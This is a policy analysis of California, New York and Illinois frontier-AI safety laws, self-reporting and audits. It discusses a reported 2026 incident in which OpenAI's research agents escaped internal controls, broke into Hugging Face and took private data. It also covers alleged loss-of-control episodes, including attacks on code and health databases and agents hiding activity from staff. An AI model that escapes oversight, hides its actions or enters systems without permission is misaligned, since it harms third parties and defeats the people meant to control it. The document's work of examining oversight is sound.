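On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

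OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify because the agents entered another company's systems and took private data. Because the definition says "could," it would also apply before anyone suffered harm, unlike most of SB 53's current definition.

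But the proposed definition would miss other important events. It would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own research systems, because they would not have compromised a third party. Nor would it cover an agent that hid its activity from OpenAI's staff, unless the agent also threatened an outsider's confidential information. It might also exclude an agent that defaced a public website without reaching private data. The proposal would work best as an addition to SB 53's four kinds of incident.

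The proposal would also leave the developer in charge of finding incidents. If Larch had to monitor its agents but could choose its own methods, it might comply by using software that missed most escapes. Monitoring gives the state information only if developers must also report what they find and someone can check how well they monitored. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI wanted rules that went beyond reporting, but the parts of the request it describes do not include an outside check.

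OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and its request came a month after the attack damaged its reputation. It said its new controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argued that large companies like OpenAI could bear such costs more easily than their competitors. A rule that helps OpenAI commercially could still be a good safety rule, but the risk to competition is a reason to apply the most expensive duties only to developers with very capable models.

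### The investigation and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack in August. At the end of September his office served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in state court in San Francisco.

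The complaint's heading cites two older bodies of law. California's unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs a community, and a court can order the person responsible to stop. Bonta is seeking such an order and civil penalties.

The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The act could still enter the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the unfair-competition law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its models, and that it did not follow its internal policies. Both allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the act requires a developer to follow only its published safety plan, so a breach of an unpublished policy would not by itself violate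 the act.

The older laws have advantages for the state. Bonta does not have to prove that the attack fitted SB 53's definition of an incident. A nuisance claim could also lead a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, while the penalty for a company that violates SB 53 is a fine. But legislators did not write the older laws with AI testing in mind, and it would be much harder to prove that a developer's research unreasonably endangered the public than that the developer had missed a reporting deadline.

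Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had seen warning signs in May and that people responsible for security in July had not understood them. This partly supports Bonta's allegations and is evidence of poor communication inside the company, but it does not show that OpenAI knew the agents would attack an outside company or that its earlier statements about safeguards were deliberately false.

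Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The opening of the complaint gives no time period for these incidents and no definition of losing control, so the total could include brief episodes that harmed nobody. Bonta does describe some serious ones, alleging that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

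If the figure is roughly right, it complicates the argument for a narrow reporting rule. Eighty detailed reports from one company might burden a small state office, but eighty short notices would not. Officials could also have learned from the notices that escapes were becoming common before one led to a serious attack. Most or all of these incidents may not have required a report under SB 53's definition, so the first annual report from Cal OES could list no critical safety incidents even if OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times.

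Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he alleges the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, even an attorney general with subpoenas had trouble getting information beyond what the company chose to share. A court could force OpenAI to produce more, but that may take months or years.

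OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives monthly updates from July to September and describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. This weighs against the idea that OpenAI kept everything secret, but it does not answer Bonta's narrower complaint, because a company can publish long reports on some incidents while withholding details of others.

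OpenAI responded to the suit itself in more general terms, saying it was strengthening its safeguards and transparency, according to AiSeek's news summary, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced, on the day Bonta sued, that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Those evaluators could notice an escape that OpenAI's own staff missed, if they can see the experimental models and the records of what the agents did. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a programme limited to models awaiting release might not have covered it.

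## The case for and against self-reporting

The disputes of 2026 exposed five weaknesses in the California and New York laws. Developers write their own standards, decide whether a duty applies to them, and hold the evidence. They also have a reason to make vague commitments, because the laws punish them for breaking specific ones, and the state may have too few staff to check compliance. Any self-reporting system leaves developers in control of the evidence and gives them some discretion over when to report. The other weaknesses come from how legislators drafted and funded these laws.

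### Self-written standards and vague promises

OpenAI's plan for regulators limits models to "acceptable" levels of risk but gives no figure for what is acceptable. SB 53 allows much weaker plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a large company could publish a plan saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The act doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model that people are already using. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

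A state can set safety standards itself and still rely on developers to report their own results. Taxpayers report their own income, but the legislature sets the tax rate. A safety law could likewise let developers report their own test results while the state decides which results call for a safeguard. The RAISE Act's June 2025 text went some way towards this by requiring reasonable protections. Newsom moved in the same direction on 18 November 2026 by proposing baseline safety standards for developers, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. He also wants mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut AI systems down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

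The best reason for a public standard is that a company bears only part of the cost of a disaster. If a pathogen made with the help of Larch, the imaginary developer with the biology test, did $50 billion of damage, Larch would go bankrupt but lose no more than it owned. A threshold that makes sense for its shareholders may therefore be too risky for everyone else. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argues for making sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

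An outside audit does not solve this problem if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits in Illinois's new law as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards". Larch could pass such an audit by following a poor plan exactly.

A separate problem is that developers can make promises too vague to break. OpenAI, for example, says in its plan that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. Developers have an incentive to write this way because they write their own plans and can be fined for breaking them. Suppose Larch thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will have to cut its forty-graduate test short this year. If the state were certain to notice and the fine were $1 million, promising forty graduates would cost Larch an expected $100,000, while promising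 "appropriate testing" would cost nothing.

Higher fines would make this worse. With a $100 million fine, the precise promise would have an expected cost of $10 million, and Larch's lawyers would probably insist on the vague one. A legislature that wants larger fines must therefore also specify how detailed a plan must be. SB 1047 did this by requiring a plan that an outsider could judge, and New York's phrase "in detail" may partly do the same.

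### Deciding whether a duty applies

California officials said OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the employers who answered researchers' letters about New York City's hiring law said the law did not cover them. Some of this discretion is unavoidable. If one of Larch's agents escapes at night, Larch's engineers will usually be the first people able to notice, and they have to recognise it as an escape.

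But the wording of a law determines how much judgement reporting requires. Engineers can argue for weeks about whether an event "demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk". They have less to argue about if the law covers any case in which an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without permission. The other organisation can sometimes confirm what happened.

The European Union has had similar trouble. Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks legal uncertainty about what the AI Act requires companies to report may be at least part of the reason. When the requirement is unclear, a company that doesn't report an incident might be hiding it or might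 honestly believe it has no duty to report it, and in either case the regulator doesn't hear about the incident from the company.

A clear definition is hard to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Cyberattacks are also much more familiar to officials than an AI agent deceiving its developer.

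### Who holds the evidence

The central question in the Midas Project's September complaint is whether OpenAI ever assigned its Astra model a loss-of-control tier, and nobody outside the company can tell. This weakness follows from self-reporting, because a state that already had the evidence would not need the report.

Other dangerous industries do not rely on reports alone. *California's Disclosure Gambit* (Stanford Law School, 2026) contrasts California's SB 53 with the rules governments developed for twentieth-century technologies that were dangerous partly because of the knowledge involved. Those rules combined physical security with inspections, verification protocols and institutional monitoring. SB 53 has no inspections. Before Illinois's governor signed that state's law, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer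 follows its own plan.

A law can make self-reports easier to check without sending in inspectors. It can require developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, as SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act did, and let the attorney general demand those records before suing. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but not the raw test results.

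Investigators would need funding as well as access to the evidence, because reading it is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. They therefore depended on OpenAI for access, budget and one of their main tools. Their findings may still be right, and some of them embarrassed the company. But an investigator who needs a company's help to read its records will find it hard to continue if the company objects.

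California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53. Five investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack, at $400,000 each for computing, would use all of that and leave nothing for lawyers. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Investigating every episode at the same price would cost more than $32 million, though most were probably simpler than the Hugging Face attack and would cost much less.

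### Too few people to check

New York City's hiring regulator missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. Understaffing weakens enforcement in general, and moving away from self-reporting would require more staff, because inspections and government laboratories need more people than an office that reads reports.

The federal government could have the same difficulty with compulsory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI had too few staff, it would miss deadlines, and developers would release models before it had finished testing them.

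Self-reporting makes understaffing easier to overlook. People notice when an inspectorate lacks the staff to carry out any inspections, but an office with nobody qualified to read Larch's summaries can still receive one every three months, file it and count Larch as compliant. New York has partly addressed this by charging large developers fees to fund its new office. The fees will help only if the office can hire people who understand the reports, often in competition with the companies that write them.

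### When breaking the rule pays

In a simple economic model, a fine deters a company only if its amount multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the company's gain from breaking the rule. A $1 million fine with a one in five chance of detection therefore deters only violations worth less than $200,000.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer", and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

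Suppose Larch has passed $500 million in annual revenue and is about to release a new model that will earn it an extra $300,000 a day in profit. In its plan, Larch promised to run the biology test, which takes three weeks, so skipping it would earn the company $6.3 million. If the state had a one-in-five chance of finding out, the expected fine would be $200,000, and even a certain fine of $1 million would leave Larch $5.3 million better off. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might count several. It would have to count at least 32 for the expected fines to exceed Larch's gain.

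The table applies the same one-in-five chance to the other laws. It assumes that the computing for Larch's model cost $200 million and that a court imposes the maximum fine.

| Law | Fine for a first violation | Expected fine | Fine for a later violation | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $200,000 | $3 million | $600,000 |
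| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | $10 million | $2 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| SB 1047, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $20 million | $4 million | $60 million | $12 million |

Only SB 1047's fine for a later violation exceeds the $6.3 million gain, and that figure is misleading because, as the table notes, the fine applied only if the violation led to harm or an imminent threat. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, and the state was certain to trace it to Larch, the expected fine for a first violation would be $20,000. That is a tenth of SB 53's expected fine, although SB 1047's maximum is twenty times higher. However, SB 1047's annual audit would have made detection more likely, and the attorney general could then have asked a court to order Larch to comply. If the auditor had arrived before the release, an order to run the test would have removed the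 benefit of skipping it.

Fines could also grow while a violation continues. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, included penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A 100-day violation could then cost Larch up to $100 million, or an expected $20 million at the same chance of detection.

These calculations use invented figures, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. SB 53's fine is large enough to deter violations of duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check. Larch might save $20,000 of staff time by not publishing a plan, but anyone who visits its website would notice, so the fine would be nearly certain. The fine is much too small to deter violations of expensive duties that outsiders cannot see, such as running a long test on an unreleased model, and these are the duties the public depends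 on most.

### Reputation, lawsuits and whistleblowers

The formula leaves out damage to reputation, which is most of what a large company fears. If customers learned about the skipped test and withdrew business worth $50 million in profit, being caught would cost Larch $51 million in total. With a one in five chance of detection, Larch would expect to lose $10.2 million, and skipping the test would no longer be profitable. The risk to its reputation could therefore deter a company far more than the fine, and SB 53 helps by giving journalists and customers a written promise to compare with the company's behaviour.

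Lawsuits could also cost developers money. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so a developer cannot assume that a $1 million fine is the most the state could make it pay. Victims of a disaster could sue for far more, up to everything the company owns.

But customers and courts can react only to what they find out. If the chance of detection fell from one in five to one in twenty, Larch's expected cost would fall from $10.2 million to about $2.6 million, and skipping the test would again be cheaper than running it. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that enforcement of SB 53 depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and that the state may enforce it only in "fairly egregious cases".

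Whistleblowers matter because they raise the chance of detection. Suppose ten people at Larch know about the skipped test, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 26%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 6%, that figure would rise to about 46%. The increase would deter Larch nearly as much as doubling every fine and lost sale, at little cost to the state.

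New York's act offers no such protection. Illinois follows California and also lets covered employees call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Competition, by contrast, raises the benefit of breaking a rule in the formula. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a sponsor of New York's law argues that a company faces pressure to skip safety steps when competitors skip them and reach the market first. If Larch's main competitor is about to release a similar model, a three-week delay could cost Larch far more than $6.3 million. A law that bound both companies equally would relieve this pressure only if each believed the state would catch the other breaking it.

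Companies don't decide everything by calculation. Larch's safety staff may want to run the test because they fear what the model can do, and a legal duty strengthens their position in an argument with the sales department. This may be one of SB 53's most useful effects, though it is almost impossible for outsiders to measure.

### The defence of self-reporting

Defenders of these laws know that disclosure is weaker than inspection. They argue that in 2025 nobody knew enough to write good technical rules, and that bad rules could have done lasting damage.

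Larch could update its own safety plan within a week, while a legislature might take a year to amend a law. If a 2024 law had required Larch's biology test and allowed the control group only a search engine, the test would have been outdated by 2026. The public had free chatbots by then, so the comparison would no longer have shown how much Larch's model added to what people already had. A rule written for chatbots that answer one person at a time would also not have covered the hundreds of agents that coordinated their work on a message board in July 2026.

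Critics of SB 1047 feared that its fixed compute threshold would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that achieved worrying capabilities through more efficient training, according to a Carnegie Endowment comparison of state bills (2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly argues that current definitions can burden relatively benign models if legislators draw them too broadly. Days after California's legislature passed a bill on outside verifiers, Albergotti (2026) complained in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that AI laws become outdated "almost immediately".

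In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His support is notable because the institute is a conservative think tank that generally favours light regulation. A disclosure law also gives legal force to commitments that companies have already chosen, so it can start quickly and requires little change from companies that were already meeting them.

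The Carnegie Endowment published a longer defence in November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had made a similar case soon after Newsom signed the act, calling SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

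The act's first year gives this argument some support. Because companies had published their plans, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards, and California learned that a company could have one plan for the state and make stricter promises elsewhere. A legislature that wants to set minimum standards can start from a dozen existing plans and their known faults.

However, much of the most important evidence did not come from legally required disclosures. Hugging Face announced the July attack, and OpenAI voluntarily gave its own account and cooperated with outside investigators.

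The disclosures also differ from company to company, which makes them hard to compare. If Larch reports a ratio of 1.8 on its biology test and another developer reports that its model is "below threshold", a legislator cannot tell which model is more dangerous. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.

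Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". As a description of current law, this is the weakest part of their case, because Cal OES reads summaries and has no right to test models, and the attorney general gets records mainly by investigating or suing. They acknowledge that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

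Several people who worked on the report helped develop the approach it defends. Singer was one of the main writers of Newsom's expert report, which first set out "trust but verify", and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of its three leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another contributor, now works at Cal OES. Their experience makes them well informed about how the law works but also gives them reasons to want it to succeed.

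The argument that rules become outdated is strong against detailed technical mandates, but it does not justify all of SB 53's gaps. A duty to report stolen model weights, protection for contractors who report dangers, and a right for the state to see test records would all still apply as models improve. Those provisions were in earlier drafts of SB 53 or in SB 1047, and legislators removed them for reasons that had little to do with the pace of research.

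State legislatures can also fix their mistakes fairly quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that many of them pass hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. A light first law is therefore easier to defend in California than in Congress, where the first version might last a decade.

### Critics who think the laws go too far

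The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, includes New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of what it considers the worst kinds of state AI policy. It warns that such laws could bury the technology in "mountains of paperwork". In *AI Policy Contagion*, it also complains that states copy one another's mandates before anyone knows whether they work. Newsom asked the legislature to fix California's rule on labelling AI-generated content before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia.

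The history of SB 53 supports this warning. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack then showed that this requirement leaves a gap in all three laws. R Street would prefer fewer mandates, but the same evidence could equally support a better definition.

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, objects to states regulating the development of frontier models at all. He argues that a company cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, whereas farmers can build different pig pens to satisfy California's rules on pork. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in the rest of the country get the changed model too, although they had no vote on California's law.

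This objection is serious against a state ban on releasing certain models and against Newsom's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, but much weaker against SB 53, which requires documents and lets developers choose how to train their models. The states also have not contradicted one another much. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard.

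It is also hard to argue that these laws cost too much for companies that already wrote safety plans voluntarily. Compulsory outside checks would raise the costs. CCIA, the technology trade group that opposed SB 53, argues that an audit requirement would add "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", and notes that the EU's code of practice sometimes accepts internal assessments.

### Evidence from other industries

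Governments have relied on self-reporting for decades in taxation, pollution control and aviation, and the clearest measurements of the results come from taxation. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated in 2022 that Americans had misreported about 1% of their wages and salaries, which employers report to the government and from which they withhold tax. Americans had misreported about 55% of the income that nobody else reports, such as much of the income from small businesses.

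People who earn wages may differ from people who run businesses, so the comparison does not prove that outside reports make people honest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides stronger evidence from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom were randomly chosen for a thorough audit. The next year, tax officials sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they knew about, but neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported, where there was almost no cheating to correct.

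A developer's account of its own tests is like income that only the taxpayer reports. The closest equivalent to an employer's report of wages would be data from companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would have required the collection of such data, but SB 53 does not. The comparison with taxes is limited because a few famous companies under constant public scrutiny may behave differently from thousands of small businesses.

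Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived part of the fine for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to study when a promise to self-police led to real improvement. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

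Companies chose whether to join the programme, so some of the difference may reflect which companies volunteered. But the finding about surveillance counts against SB 53, under which the state mostly sees what developers send it. The finding about poor records also suggests that self-reporting is least effective at the companies where the public most needs it to work.

Aviation has had more success in getting near misses reported. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not punish anyone and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. This gives pilots a reason to report, and they often know that a controller or a radar record could reveal the mistake anyway.

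SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but no comparable protection from penalties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) argues that this assurance encourages companies to share information quickly. California could easily adopt the same principle, as long as a report did not excuse a company that had deliberately ignored its plan.

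The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how badly self-testing can fail when nobody else measures the result. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed the official laboratory tests. Volkswagen later admitted that it had installed software that detected tests and reduced emissions during them. The researchers could test the cars without any records from Volkswagen, but they could not have independently tested an AI model that its developer uses only inside the company.

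## Laws and bills that require or prepare for outside audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year. California followed in September with two laws that prepare for AI auditors but don't require anyone to use one. Virginia had already ordered a study of licensing AI auditors. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift away from relying only on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. An audit lets someone other than the developer see the evidence, but its value depends on what the auditor has to check.

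### The bargain in the first version of SB 813

Earlier attempts to require audits had failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators removed the audit clauses from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before passing them. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, instead gave developers an incentive to have a private body certify their models, because people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win in court.

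According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion and models that escape or act on their own. The certifiers would have set requirements for AI models and applications, certified those that met them and withdrawn certification from any that stopped doing so. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in Colorado's 2024 act.

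Suppose a certified model from Larch, the imaginary developer with the biology test, helps someone start an outbreak. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims already have to prove that Larch was careless. Under the bill, the certificate would also have counted in Larch's favour until the victims produced enough evidence to rebut it, and most of that evidence would be in Larch's files.

Certification appealed to the state because it would have given developers a reason to accept outside examination voluntarily. If a $1 million certificate cut Larch's expected legal costs by $3 million a year, Larch would probably buy one. Private certifiers could also update their requirements faster than a legislature can amend a law.

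But Larch would also have had reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose one certifier insists on a new three-week biology test, while another accepts a summary of last year's results. Both certificates give the same legal protection, and the second saves Larch the $6.3 million in profit that a three-week delay would cost. A certifier that loses clients this way may lower its requirements. The bill would have had the attorney general set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans, but these would have limited this competition only if the attorney general's staff could recognise a weak test.

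The state Senate's judiciary committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2026, McNerney had replaced the bill's earlier scheme with a state commission that would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the bill no longer included the presumption of reasonable care.

### What Illinois requires

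Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. A separate bill from the same session, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also included audits of large frontier developers, along with child protection plans for chatbots.

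Most of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, resembles California's SB 53. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires safety plans to cover the same ten topics. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York. They must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make the summaries easier for outsiders to compare.

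The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety plan and an annual audit begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act, the one DLA Piper (2026) describes as covering frontier AI frameworks. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow its safety plan, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

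The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor does not have to determine whether a developer reported every incident it should have. That was the main question about SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. The auditor would still learn something about incidents, because the safety plan must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the auditor checks whether staff followed the plan.

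The Illinois act sets a stricter audit standard for federal rules than for itself. A developer may follow a federal rule instead of the act only if, among other conditions, that rule requires independent audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting. The act does not expressly require audits of incident reporting.

A developer that fails to have an audit or ignores its safety plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can sue.

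### One audit from engagement to publication

Larch earned more than $500 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a safety plan from that day. The act gives a developer that has just reached this size 90 days before the audit requirement applies, so the requirement applies to Larch from 31 March.

Larch chooses its own auditor, a firm called Harrow. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Harrow must have shown that it is competent to do the audit, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Larch agrees to pay $600,000, none of which can depend on what Harrow finds.

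Harrow's staff then visit Larch's offices. They are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything Larch has published under the act. Larch may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

They begin with the biology test. Larch promised forty graduates in its plan, but the records list twelve. A manager explains that the others dropped out and that waiting for replacements would have delayed the release. Harrow has to decide whether this is a material deviation and whether Larch still "substantially complied" with the law. It also compares the records with Larch's transparency report, in which Larch said the model had passed "our standard test". The section Harrow is auditing includes the ban on false statements, so Harrow has to consider whether that description was misleading.

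Harrow must also assess Larch's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the plan had enough authority. Under the plan, the chief safety officer has the final decision. But according to the minutes of the release meeting, she asked for a two-week delay and the head of sales overruled her. Harrow can therefore learn more about how Larch makes decisions from the minutes than from the plan.

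Harrow's report describes the missing graduates, Larch's explanation and how Larch could avoid the problem next time. It also names the people who worked on the audit, discloses any conflicts of interest, and explains how they did the audit and what kinds of information they read. The lead auditor signs it.

If Larch receives the report on 1 October, it has until 31 October to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Larch keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards.

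The attorney general could now sue Larch for breaking its plan, with much better evidence than a published safety plan provides. But the model has been on sale for months, and the act gives neither Harrow nor the state the power to withdraw it. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Larch must hire an auditor every year, but the 30 days start only when Larch receives the report, so a slow audit of its conduct in 2028 might not appear until 2029.

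### Following a plan and having an adequate one

If Larch had used all forty graduates and the safety officer had approved the release, Harrow could have reported that Larch complied, even if the test was too small to show whether the model was dangerous.

Larch's plan sets the danger threshold at a doubling of the graduates' success rate. If the model really does double it, from 30% to 60%, a test with 20 graduates in each group would still measure a ratio below two about 45% of the time, by chance alone. Larch could follow its plan exactly, get a reassuring result and release a dangerous model, and a compliance audit would find nothing wrong.

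An auditor who judged whether the plan was adequate would ask for more graduates, or for a lower threshold to allow for chance. To judge plans consistently, auditors need a standard from outside the plan, which Illinois does not provide. Its act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to conduct an audit, not how much help with a pathogen is too much.

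Without a public standard for judging whether a safety plan is adequate, an auditor would have to substitute its own opinion for the developer's, and another auditor might disagree. A private firm would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear. Legislators therefore have good reason to set minimum standards before asking auditors to judge adequacy.

Checking compliance is still useful. Staff who know that an auditor will read the test records have a stronger reason to run the whole test. This kind of auditor could also find out whether OpenAI had done the loss-of-control assessment that the Midas Project complained was missing.

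Vague plans are harder to audit. If a developer's plan promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has little to compare the developer's records with. A clause dropped from SB 53 would have required auditors to point out unclear passages, but Illinois's law has no such requirement.

### California's voluntary framework

In June 2026, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they would amend SB 813 to work alongside her bill on auditors, AB 1405, according to MLex (2026). A version of SB 813 analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covered audits of whether an AI system complied with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could have addressed whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The final law's definition of a covered audit includes only assessments of the controls, processes or systems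 that a company needs to comply with state law.

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September. The laws do not require any company to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out requiring an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary.

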